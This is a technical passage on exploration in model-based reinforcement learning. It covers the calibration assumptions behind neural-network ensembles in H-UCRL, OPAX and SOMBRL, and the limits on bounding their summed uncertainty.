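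Curi and colleagues therefore assume that the model is calibrated. They note that neural networks are not calibrated in general but can be recalibrated afterwards. Recalibration compares predictions with held-out data and adjusts the width of the band until it covers the right proportion of outcomes. This is weaker than the theorem's assumption that the band holds at all inputs and all times simultaneously. Held-out transitions come from states that earlier policies visited, and an optimistic planner is designed to leave those states. The experiments with H-UCRL, OPAX and SOMBRL measured rewards and the ensembles' own uncertainty, which don't show how often the true next state was inside the band.

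Ensembles also lack a bound on summed uncertainty. Retraining an ensemble can increase σ at some inputs, which new data cannot do for a GP with a fixed kernel, and there is no determinant that measures the total. There is no known general bound showing that the model complexity M_N of an ensemble grows more slowly than the number of runs.

An exception is a network whose hidden layers stay fixed while a Bayesian linear model learns the last layer. The hidden layers then supply D fixed features, so the linear bound on γ_n applies. With D = 256, λ = 0.01, n = 1,000 and features scaled to length at most 1, this bound is about 760 nats, and the variances along any path add up to at most 331, compared with a largest possible total of 1,000. The guarantee no longer holds once the hidden layers are retrained on new data.

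Sukhija and colleagues extend the theory of SOMBRL to neural networks, assuming the networks are well calibrated. An ensemble has no γ_n for setting the weight of the exploration bonus, and they chose the weight empirically in their experiments.
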